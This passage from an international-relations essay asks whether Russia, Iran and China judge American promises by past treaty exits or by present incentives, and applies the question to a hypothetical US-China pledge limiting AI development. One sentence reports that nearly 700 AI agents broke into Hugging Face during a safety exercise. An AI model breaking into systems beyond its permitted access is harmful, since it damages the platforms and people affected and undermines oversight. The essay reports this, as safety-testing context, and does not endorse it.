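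Counting exits can also misrepresent a state's record. In January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that only a handful were formal intergovernmental organizations, of which the United States belongs to about 90. One was the International Tropical Timber Organization. Some of the other bodies, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so the United States could not withdraw from them. By Helfer's reasoning, a long list might still suggest a general reluctance to cooperate. But if Schmidt is right about direct experience, Chinese leaders would care less about the total than about which of the abandoned agreements China had joined.

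## Did Russia and Iran treat American promises differently after American exits?

Russia and Iran both kept negotiating with the United States after it left agreements with them. Few of the exits in Schmidt's study were from security treaties, so these two cases are a better guide to how a rival reacts when an exit affects its own security.

If leaders judge American promises by the record, an exit should lead them to refuse new deals or ask for more protection. They might want benefits sooner, a guarantee that the next president will stay in, or obligations they can reverse if the United States leaves. If they look only at present power and interests, they should set tougher terms when they grow stronger or have more at stake, and easier ones when they grow weaker, whatever happened to the last agreement.

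### Refusing a deal and raising its price

A state that trusts a partner less may still deal with it. Suppose a deal requires Iran to give up nuclear equipment it values at 40 in return for sanctions relief, which is worth 60 if the United States stays in the deal and nothing if it leaves. If Iran thinks there is a 0.8 chance the Americans will stay, the relief has an expected value of 0.8 × 60, or 48, and Iran should accept. If an earlier American exit lowers Iran's estimate to 0.5, the expected value falls to 30, and Iran should refuse the same terms.

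It could still accept different ones. If 24 of the 60 arrived at the start, in a form that the United States could not take back, the deal would be worth:

24 + 0.5 × 36 = 42

Iran could also accept if the equipment were easy to rebuild. If it could recover 30 of the 40 after an American exit, its expected loss would be 40 − 0.5 × 30, or 25, which is less than the 30 it expects to gain.

In both cases the full price is still 60. A stronger Iran might ask for 90 even if it trusted the United States completely, so the size of a demand is a poor measure of distrust. Asking for early payment and reversible steps is a better sign, but not a conclusive one. A government that is short of money also wants to be paid early, and a government may distrust a promise because of what the other side would gain by breaking it now. The best evidence for past actions theory would be a demand for protection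 that appeared after an exit while the balance of power stayed roughly the same.

### How diagnostic were the exits?

The exits in the table differ in how diagnostic they were, meaning how much more likely an unreliable state was than a reliable one to make them. The last row covers the presidential memorandum of 7 January 2026 on leaving 66 international bodies. Sikkink, a human rights scholar at Harvard, counts only about 8 of the 35 bodies outside the United Nations system as clearly resting on a treaty or similar agreement between governments.

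| American exit | Legal form | Stated reason | Other members | How diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 2002 | Treaty with Senate approval; six months' notice | New missile threats from smaller states | Russia | Fairly: Washington did not accuse Russia of cheating |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2018 | Political commitment; no Senate vote | Limits that expired, and no limits on missiles | Iran, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany, the EU | Highly for promises that rest on one president's authority, less so for treaties |
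| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 2019 | Treaty with Senate approval; six months' notice | A Russian missile that violated the treaty | Russia and other former Soviet states | Weakly, if the accusation was true |
| Open Skies Treaty, 2020 | Treaty with Senate approval; six months' notice | Russian restrictions on observation flights | Russia, Canada and most European states | Moderately: allies with the same complaint stayed in |
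| Memorandum on 66 bodies, 2026 | Mostly not treaties | "Contrary to the interests of the United States" | Varied; almost every state belongs to the climate convention | Weakly for each body, more so for the list as a whole |

The Iran deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, and international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. But the deal was a political commitment that the Senate had never approved. In March 2015, before the negotiators had finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it. The American exit therefore confirmed a known weakness of such agreements and showed less about how the United States treats ratified treaties.

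The United States justified leaving the INF Treaty, which banned land-based intermediate-range missiles, by accusing Russia of deploying one. NATO governments accepted the accusation and Russia denied it, but Russian leaders knew what their missile could do. If the accusation was true, even a reliable state might have left, so Russian leaders learned little about American reliability from the exit, whatever their diplomats said in public. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party to the treaty, was free to build such missiles. An observer who thought this was the real motive would learn more about American reliability from the exit.

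The agreements in the 2026 memorandum include the UN climate convention of 1992, which the Senate approved. Zelinsky (2026), in *The Cost of US Withdrawal From 66 International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, notes that the convention requires a year's notice, so the United States would leave in early 2027. He expects that rejoining would need another two-thirds vote in the Senate. If he is right, a future president who wanted to restore the commitment might be unable to.

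### Russia after the ABM Treaty

On 14 June 2002, the day after the American exit from the ABM Treaty took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The Russian parliament had approved START II two years earlier on condition that the ABM Treaty survived, so the announcement may not have been the retaliation for a lost promise that it appears to be. Russia also had a present reason to keep those missiles, because extra warheads are a cheap way to overwhelm a missile defence. Since START II had never entered into force, Russia lost little by dropping it.

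Russia remained willing to make agreements with the United States. In May 2002, after President Bush had given notice but before the exit took effect, President Putin signed a treaty under which each country would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. The Russian parliament approved it a year later. Bush had been willing to rely on parallel declarations, but Russia insisted on a legally binding treaty. It also wanted both sides to destroy the warheads they removed, so that the Americans could not put them back.

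Past actions theory predicts demands like these. But Russia dropped its demand that the warheads be destroyed, which is easier to explain by its weakness at the time. Its missiles were ageing, it could not afford to replace them all, and it would have had to make large cuts with or without a treaty.

Russia also accepted treaties that were easier to leave. The ABM Treaty required six months' notice, but the 2002 treaty and its successor, New START, required only three. Short notice suits a government that wants to be able to leave quickly itself, but one mainly worried about another American exit would have wanted more warning.

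In the negotiations for New START, signed in 2010, Russia tried to recover some of the limits on missile defence that had ended with the ABM Treaty. It got a sentence in the preamble about the link between offensive and defensive weapons, and a ban on converting long-range missile launchers to hold interceptors. It then declared that it might leave New START if American defences grew enough to threaten its forces. This is the closest Russia came to demanding better terms after an American exit. But Russia would have wanted limits on missile defence even if it had trusted every American promise, because the defences could weaken its deterrent.

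By January 2021 the United States had also left the Iran deal, the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty. Russia still agreed, within days of President Biden's inauguration, to extend New START for five years without new conditions. Putin had offered an unconditional extension in December 2019, while Trump was in office, so Russia's willingness did not depend on the change of president. The strong form of past actions theory cannot easily explain why three American exits in three years did not lead Russia to ask for more.

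Russia did demand guarantees after the United States left Open Skies, a treaty that let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, but it demanded them from the remaining members. It wanted written promises that they would not pass pictures of Russia to Washington, and it left in December 2021 after failing to get them. Russia was worried about a present problem, the close American allies still in the treaty.

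### The end of New START

VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, citing the Russian state broadcaster RT, reports that New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles. In February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and refused the inspections the treaty provided for, though it promised to respect the limits. By then both countries had damaged the arms control system, so Russian leaders had less reason to see unreliability as peculiarly American.

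New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. According to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Moscow newspaper Kommersant, Washington was not interested because it did not want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own.

The offer was strange if Russian leaders had concluded that American promises were worthless. It did not provide for inspections, so Russia would have had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to check American compliance. But Russia would have risked little in a single year, and the arrangement suited a government already paying for a war. Current calculus theory therefore explains the offer well. It also explains the American response, because the obstacle was China's growing arsenal rather than Russia's record.

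It is unclear whether the two governments reached an informal understanding when New START lapsed. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, an episode of their arms control podcast, mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. But Kommersant described the period after the expiry as the first since the 1970s with no treaties limiting the two arsenals, no tacit understandings about them and no talks on new treaties.

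In October 2026 the Kremlin called for urgent negotiations. Its spokesman said they would have to take account of the British and French arsenals, which would make a deal harder to reach. But Moscow had made similar demands in the Cold War, long before the American exits. It also had a new reason to make them, since VietNamNet reports that France had announced plans to enlarge its arsenal and stop disclosing its size.

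The presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no plans for arms control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has less reason to accept limits, because it has a little over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. China might therefore refuse even if the United States had never left a treaty.

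### Iran from the exit to the strikes of 2025

After Trump left the nuclear deal in May 2018, Iran stayed within its limits for another year, hoping European governments would find a way to keep trading with it. The United States brought back its sanctions in stages. In early May 2019 it stopped exempting Iran's remaining oil customers, and within a week Iran announced it would start exceeding the limits. It did so in steps about 60 days apart and said it would reverse them if it received the promised benefits.

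Iran's delay in dropping the limits suggests that it was responding mainly to its loss of income. It had accepted the limits in return for trade and dropped them when the trade stopped. A government with no opinion about American reliability might have done the same. Iran's terms for new talks are better evidence of whether it distrusted American promises. In September 2019 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, tried to arrange a meeting between Trump and Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, but Rouhani insisted that the United States lift sanctions first. That demand is consistent with distrust, since a government that expects a promise to be broken will ask for the benefits in advance, but Iran also badly needed the money.

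In the 2021 and 2022 talks on restoring the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it. The Biden administration replied that it could not bind its successors. Iran then sought substitutes, such as time to check that sanctions relief was working, protection for foreign companies if sanctions returned, and permission to store advanced centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, rather than destroy them. These demands addressed how the deal had failed, and Iran made them to a president who wanted to rejoin it. They are the best evidence from either country that an exit changed a rival's terms. But Iran may also have wanted to gain time by asking for something Biden could not give, since it was enriching more uranium throughout the talks.

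In April 2025 Iran began negotiating with Trump, the president who had left the nuclear deal. If an exit were enough to make a rival refuse to negotiate, Iran had more reason to refuse him than any other American leader. But Iran was weaker by then. Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and damaged Iranian air defences, and the Assad government in Syria had fallen. Iran therefore needed a deal more, which is consistent with current calculus theory.

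Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, two days before the next round of talks, and American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then stopped inspectors from visiting the bombed sites. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) describes this as a violation of Iran's safeguards agreement. After the attacks, an Iranian negotiator had to consider both whether the United States would keep an agreement and whether it would permit an attack during the negotiations.

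### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, after further nuclear negotiations had made little progress. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of global oil and liquefied gas supplies. According to *No final deal talks without respect for commitments, Araghchi says* (Poladova, 2026), a ceasefire that Pakistan helped to arrange came on 7 April, and the two presidents signed a memorandum on 18 June.

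The full text appears in Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026). The United States would begin to lift its naval blockade on signing and finish within 30 days. It would also issue waivers for Iranian oil exports at once and make frozen Iranian funds available. Negotiations on a final deal, which would cover the nuclear programme, would start only after these measures had begun, and only if they continued. Meanwhile, Iran would use its "best efforts" to let commercial ships through the strait and would leave its nuclear programme as it was.

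Iran had accepted almost the opposite order in 2015. The table compares the 2015 terms with the memorandum and with Iran's position in November 2026.

| | 2015 nuclear deal | June 2026 memorandum | Iran's terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first on the main issues | Iran cuts back its nuclear programme, then gets sanctions relief | The United States starts to ease the blockade, oil sanctions and the freeze on funds before final talks | The United States lifts the blockade, releases funds and restores oil sales before substantive talks |
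| What Iran does early | Ships out most of its uranium, removes about two thirds of its centrifuges and fills a reactor core with concrete | Lets ships through the strait and keeps its nuclear programme unchanged | Reopens the strait and promises to discuss its nuclear programme later |
| Protection if the United States leaves | Iran may stop complying | Iran may suspend the final talks; a binding UN resolution would endorse any final deal | Assurances that war will not resume |

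By 2026 Iran was asking for payment sooner and offering steps that it could reverse more easily. It could close the strait again in days, whereas recovering uranium it had shipped abroad would have taken longer. One would expect both changes if the American exit and attacks had made Iran less willing to trust the United States.

Iran also had more to bargain with than in 2015, because it now controlled a closed strait that the rest of the world wanted open. Dawn's *After the US-Iran MoU* reports that Tehran thought its military gains in the war entitled it to stricter control of shipping there. The memorandum committed the United States to work with regional partners on a plan of at least $300 billion for Iran's reconstruction. Iran's bargaining power explains a demand for that much money better than its distrust does, since even a trusting government would ask for it if it thought it could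 get it.

The memorandum called for a binding UN resolution, but this was weak protection. The Security Council had also endorsed the 2015 deal, and the United States still left. The United States could also veto any attempt by the Council to enforce the new resolution.

### The collapse of the memorandum

The arrangement lasted less than a month. Geo News' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) explains that the two governments read its terms on the strait differently. Iran thought the United States had recognised its right to manage the whole waterway, while the United States thought Iran had promised only to let ships pass. Iran fired on ships that it accused of using an unapproved route. On 7 July the United States revoked the licence that had allowed Iran to sell oil, calling Iranian actions in the strait "wholly unacceptable".

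The frozen funds caused another quarrel. Vice President JD Vance said the United States and Qatar would control the money and that Iran could spend it on American corn, soy and wheat, although the memorandum let Iran's central bank choose whom to pay. On 30 June Qatar said it had not transferred the $6 billion in Iranian assets held there. Iran declared the memorandum no longer binding in mid-July and accused the Americans of repeated violations, according to Pakistan Today's *Iran withdraws from Islamabad MoU, vows to defend every inch* (2026).

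In the earlier calculation, an initial payment of 24 protected Iran because the United States could not take it back. The oil licence gave Iran less protection, because Washington could revoke it at any time and Iran would keep only the income from oil already sold. Cash in an account that Iran controlled would have protected it better.

Iran toughened its terms after the collapse. Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens*, a Reuters report of 17 November, describes talks stuck on who should move first. In June Iran had required only that the Americans start lifting the blockade and making funds available, but now it wanted the blockade lifted and the assets released before substantive talks began. Republic World's *‘Risk of Renewed Conflict’* reports that Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran would negotiate over its most highly enriched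 uranium but would not send it abroad. Iran had therefore ruled out repeating the least reversible step it took in 2015.

These terms are consistent with a loss of trust after the June agreement failed, but Iran's leaders were also more confident. They had increased their demands after the Republican Party's losses in the American midterm elections on 3 November, according to Khaleej Times, and believed that delay favoured them. That part of the change fits current calculus theory. The elections cannot explain the whole change, because on 31 October Araghchi had already declined Vance's proposal for direct talks, saying there was "no need to meet with the Americans at this stage".

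Iran kept exchanging messages through Qatar and Pakistan, although Asianet Newsable's *Tehran Demands Guarantees Before Any Future Agreements With Washington* quotes Araghchi as saying that the June memorandum was "no longer on the table". The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) describes a seven-day Iranian proposal to reopen the strait in return for American steps, including some that the United States had promised in June. Such a short exchange limits what either side can lose if the other fails to act.

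Washington was also holding out for better terms. Secretary of State Marco Rubio rejected Iran's seven conditions for a ceasefire and reopening the strait, according to NDTV Profit's *Iran's Foreign Minister Araghchi Outlines US Deal Terms, Dismisses Any Agreement*. JNS's *Trump signals renewed Iran strikes after New Year if no deal reached* (2026) reports that Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal, and ten days later that he was inclined to resume strikes in the new year if none was reached. On 1 December a Qatari official told reporters that efforts to revive the talks were continuing, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). The lack of a deal in early December is therefore weak evidence about how much Iran distrusted American promises.

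### Why Iran raised its price more than Russia

Part of the difference lies in what each country would lose if the United States left. Under New START, both sides accepted the same limits. If the Americans had withdrawn and added warheads, Russia could have added its own. Iran gave up uranium and centrifuges in return for sanctions relief, which an American president could cancel alone. Iran took years to rebuild its programme, while the Americans could restore sanctions within months. In the earlier calculation, a state that can recover most of what it gives up may accept a deal even if it expects the other side to leave.

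Russia's willingness to sign therefore does not prove that its trust was intact. Its leaders might have thought another American exit quite likely and still preferred a few years of limits and inspections to none. The Russian case is good evidence that exits do not make a rival refuse every deal, but weaker evidence that they leave its beliefs unchanged.

Iran also faced sanctions and sabotage, not just the American exit. It began to exceed the deal's limits only after the last sanctions exemptions for its oil customers ended. In April 2021, days after sabotage at its Natanz enrichment site, it announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons. Sanctions and force therefore explain the timing of some of its largest nuclear steps better than the exit does.

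The 2018 exit most clearly affected the guarantees that Iran demanded in 2021 and 2022, when it wanted protection against a future president who might restore sanctions. By November 2026 Iran mainly wanted protection against another war, and Araghchi justified this by pointing out that fighting had resumed 15 days after the June agreement. After two wars and a failed ceasefire, Iranian leaders had so many other reasons to distrust the United States that the exit may have added little. It is impossible to tell from their recent terms how much it added.

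The Americans also asked for protection. They wanted verifiable nuclear commitments from the outset and written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its stock of enriched uranium and not resume enrichment. Since each government wanted the other to commit first, some of Iran's demands may simply be normal between enemies. Washington could also cite Iran's record, because Iran had shut inspectors out of the bombed sites.

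A failed agreement can also change who is willing to negotiate. Alan Eyre, a former American diplomat who worked on the nuclear talks, told Reuters that Iranian hardliners had seen Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, the chief negotiator of the June memorandum, suffer politically for it. "Everyone is scared of being the softest hardliner," he said. An Iranian official might oppose a new deal to protect his career, even if he thought the Americans would keep it. Under current calculus theory, that fear could count as one of Iran's present interests, but it exists because an earlier agreement failed.

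### The missing private papers

Press drew his evidence about Berlin and Cuba from archives in which officials explained their judgments to one another. Historians have no comparable records for Russian policy since 2002 or Iranian policy since 2018. They have treaty texts, the dates when governments acted, and reports of negotiating positions, often from unnamed officials. These sources show what a government asked for but seldom show its reasons.

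In November 2026, for example, Iran wanted its oil sales restored before talks began. Its leaders may have remembered the American exit in 2018, needed the money, or believed that the closed strait allowed them to insist. Any of these reasons would have led to the same demand. Araghchi said that a committee of Iran's Supreme National Security Council would review any proposed agreement, and its minutes might show which reason persuaded the members. They might also show whether Iran's request for a guarantee in 2021 was serious or a way to delay the talks.

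Private papers could also reveal deals that neither government ever proposed. If Russian officials decided after 2002 that some kinds of agreement with Washington were too risky to suggest, the treaties Russia did sign would make it look more trusting than it was.

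## Should the record change how China reads an American pledge on AI?

By early December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other about serious incidents. None of their agreements limits what either country may develop, so an American pledge of restraint is still hypothetical. Suppose, as in the opening example, that the United States promised not to train AI systems beyond a certain capability level as long as China did the same. Chinese leaders could judge that promise by the American record, by present American incentives or by both.

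### What the two governments have agreed

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Trump's preferred name for the technology. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

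The channel would depend on each government's willingness to report its own problems. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents at home, then agree on a threshold for telling each other (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, described a wider agenda in a speech on 10 November. He said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). They scheduled the next session for 27 November (United Daily News, *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026).

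Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent called this one of the main achievements of the trip. Trump also announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

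The official Chinese account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate more about AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The account mentions neither guardrails nor military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

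If Bessent's description is accurate, the agreement extends an earlier one. In Lima in 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published before the Shenzhen meeting, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. Trump and Xi may take the matter further at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. ETV Bharat's *Trump Says He Doesn't Expect Putin To Attend Florida G20 Summit* (2026) says they are likely to meet there.

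### Reasons to set the record aside

China never belonged to the ABM, INF or Open Skies treaties, so the United States broke no bargain with China by leaving them. Schmidt found that an exit mainly reduced cooperation with the treaty's other members. On that evidence, Russia has more reason than China to hold these three exits against the United States.

AI also differs from the subjects of those treaties. Governments own missiles and surveillance aircraft and can usually count them, whereas private companies develop the most advanced AI systems and sell them for ordinary commercial uses. Nobody knows how much military advantage a lead in AI would bring. According to the weak form of past actions theory, observers learn less from a record when the new case differs this much from the old ones.

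Chinese leaders also have much present evidence of what the United States wants. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins SI wins," using his abbreviation for super intelligence, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). A government that believes this has a strong motive to break a limit on development.

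Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced AI chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* explains that the rule aims to stop Chinese firms using American chips through data centres in other countries. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though US-headquartered companies are exempt. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was working on chip controls against China while he prepared AI talks with Beijing.

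The controls can also make an American promise of restraint harder to believe. If the United States broke a limit on development, China's main response would be to resume its own development, and it would need chips to do that. Without them, it could do less to punish the breach. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none. He also acknowledged that China would then make its own, so the American advantage may not last.

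The midterm elections on 3 November gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump now had less room to deliver on his promises. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects Democrats to press for stricter chip controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A Chinese official could learn all this from the news without considering the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty.

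Some present incentives favour restraint, however. VOA's article on the incident channel reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. KJZZ links Trump's interest in guardrails to a series of technology outages that led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Some Democrats also support limits on AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Current calculus theory therefore implies that Chinese leaders should ask whether Washington fears uncontrolled AI more than losing its lead, rather than dismiss every American pledge.

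### Reasons to use the record

China belonged to two agreements that the United States left, the Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement on climate change. After leaving the Iran deal, which China had helped to negotiate, the United States imposed sanctions on Chinese companies for carrying Iranian oil.

The climate case is closer to a mutual pledge of restraint. In November 2014, Presidents Obama and Xi jointly announced targets for limiting their countries' greenhouse gas emissions, which helped lead to the Paris Agreement. The United States left that agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Each change followed a change of party in the White House. The exits did little damage to China's security, because China's emissions target did not leave it exposed if American emissions rose. But Chinese officials had negotiated a limit with one president and seen the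 next abandon it.

The short American record on AI shows a similar pattern. In 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society, that channel did not survive the change of president either, mainly because of how the American side had staffed it. But Trump appears to have built on the Lima understanding about nuclear weapons, which Biden negotiated.

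The three arms control treaties may also be more informative than China's absence from them suggests. The ABM Treaty prevented the United States from building a technology it wanted, and Washington left without accusing Russia of cheating. That makes the treaty the closest precedent for a limit on AI. The exit affected China too, because in 2002 China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States, far fewer than Russia, and even a modest missile defence might have stopped some of them.

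No agreement the United States has left resembles the hypothetical AI pledge in both subject and members. The ABM Treaty was similar in subject, but China was not a member. China was party to the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal, but the first limited emissions and the second limited Iran's nuclear programme. If the weak form of past actions theory is right, these exits should lower China's confidence somewhat, but less than an American exit from an arms control treaty with China would have.

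The record becomes more useful when present evidence conflicts. Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to Arab News' *US, China to set up ‘communication channel’ for AI incidents*. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. But in a Fox News interview that week he said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules, and on 20 November he announced the guardrails. A Chinese official could not tell from these statements what Trump would do if a limit began to hurt American companies, but she might learn something from what American presidents did when earlier agreements became inconvenient.

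Chinese leaders would also have to predict what later presidents will do. Trump has about two years left in office, so a five-year limit agreed now would depend on at least one successor. According to CNA, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem while the two of them were "in charge of things". Even if Xi believed him, the assurance would expire with Trump's presidency. Chinese leaders can learn little from present facts about who will win in 2028 or what that person will think of a limit on AI, and what happened after past changes of president is some of the best evidence they have.

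### How Chinese analysts describe American incentives

Chinese analysts who commented on the Shenzhen meeting mostly discussed present American strategy. Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, told Bloomberg that the meeting would not change "the fundamental choices the US has made" to compete with China. Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seemed to want both countries to manage AI's risks while it kept its technological advantage.

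Cui's analysis suggests why China might reject a limit even if it fully trusted the United States. If both countries stopped at their present level, the American lead would last as long as the limit did. China makes a similar objection to nuclear arms talks. Global Times describes three-way negotiations as "neither fair nor realistic" while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the American and Russian ones. A Chinese refusal would therefore be weak evidence of distrust. China would find it easier to accept a common ceiling that neither country had yet reached, although the United States would then give up the chance to get there first.

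A text from Tsinghua CISS, the international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, stresses interests that China and the United States share. It warns that governments could mistake a cyber incident caused by AI for a deliberate attack because they already distrust each other. It also argues that neither country would benefit if small groups could use AI to make biological weapons. Edelman, an American participant in unofficial talks with Tsinghua, reasons similarly in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), saying that the talks rest on "mutual interest" rather than "mutual trust".

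Guo comes closest to judging the United States by its record. Each country had agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods from the other, but they had not yet finalised the deal. Speaking to CNA, she asked how the two governments could discuss a broader deal if they could not deliver "even on this small amount of products". Her remark concerns both governments and a delay of only a few months, but she treats conduct on one promise as evidence about another. She also told CNA that China saw an internal fight in Washington and did not know whom it could talk to. That concern is about present conditions, though earlier reversals may have taught Chinese officials to worry about them.

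None of these comments mentions an American treaty exit, which is consistent with current calculus theory. But the evidence is thin. Journalists had asked about a summit, not about American reliability since 2002, and Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group. Officials who think American unreliability is obvious might also have no reason to mention it. Press's critics raised the same problem about silence in the archives.

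Chinese officials may also connect subjects that American officials try to keep apart. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat AI in the 2024 talks as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, while the United States treated it as a specialised matter of security and risk. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the resulting mismatch in Geneva between technical experts on one side and political and foreign policy officials on the other. Bessent insists that competition will not affect the agreement on military AI. But if Chinese leaders still see the relationship as a whole, a broken promise on chips or tariffs could reduce their confidence in a promise on AI.

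### How tempting would a breach be?

Whether the record should affect China's decision depends partly on how much the United States would gain by breaking its word. In the model with two types of state, an unprovoked exit lowered belief in the next promise from 0.50 to 0.30 when the temptation to break it was moderate. The exit made no difference when temptation was very low or extreme. "AI pledge" could mean several different promises, and the temptation to break them would differ. The table places each promise by rough judgement.

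| American promise | Gain from breaking it | How China might find out | Likely temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test advanced models before release | Slightly earlier release | Published test results, or their absence | Low |
| Report serious AI incidents | Less embarrassment, and better protection of secrets | Damage in China, press reports or leaks | Low to moderate |
| Keep humans in control of major military operations | Faster decisions in combat | Perhaps only after an accident | Low in peacetime, higher in war |
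| Stop development beyond a set capability | A growing commercial and military lead | Satellites, chip records, inspections or informants | Moderate to extreme |

The agreement Bessent described belongs in the third row. In peacetime neither government gains much by letting a machine start a major operation. War could change that, because the side that decides faster may win. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army already wants AI to speed up its decisions. He fears that commanders under pressure would come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two governments define which decisions humans must make. If they did, an official could truthfully report that a human had approved every strike, even if that human simply approved whatever the machine recommended.

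A limit on development is harder to place, because American leaders may disagree about how much a lead is worth. If they believe that the first country to build a far more capable system could use it to disable its rival's weapons, or to speed up AI research so much that the rival never catches up, no later penalty would outweigh the gain. Even a state with a perfect record might then break its promise. Chinese leaders who thought Washington believed this should distrust the pledge, whatever the United States had done about earlier treaties.

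But winning the race would be worth much less if the winner could not control what it had built. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence far more capable than people in every field. An American president who agreed with him would have little reason to break the limit, since an uncontrolled system would endanger the United States too. The temptation to break it therefore depends on how decisive American leaders think a lead would be and whether they think they could control the result, and China cannot observe either belief directly.

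China's position in the AI race also matters. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that the United States was ahead but China was close enough to believe it could catch up. A narrow lead gives each side reason to fear that a short period of cheating would change who is ahead. With a much wider lead, the United States would have less need to cheat to stay ahead, but China could do less in response if it cheated anyway.

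### What verification changes

Verification means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. It makes cheating less attractive by raising the chance of detection and shortening the time before it happens. Faster detection can be very important when progress is rapid.

A common measure of progress in AI is the task horizon, the length of task that a system completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for it. Suppose the United States secretly continues development while China stops, and that the horizon of American systems keeps doubling at a steady rate. The growth during the breach is:

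growth = 2^(months hidden / months per doubling)

If the length of the tasks AI systems can do doubles every four months, a breach hidden for six months would increase it by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8. Under a limit of 40-hour tasks, a working week, China's systems would remain at the limit while American ones could do tasks of about 113 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

| Months before China discovers the breach | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if horizons double every 7 months |
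|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 3.3 |

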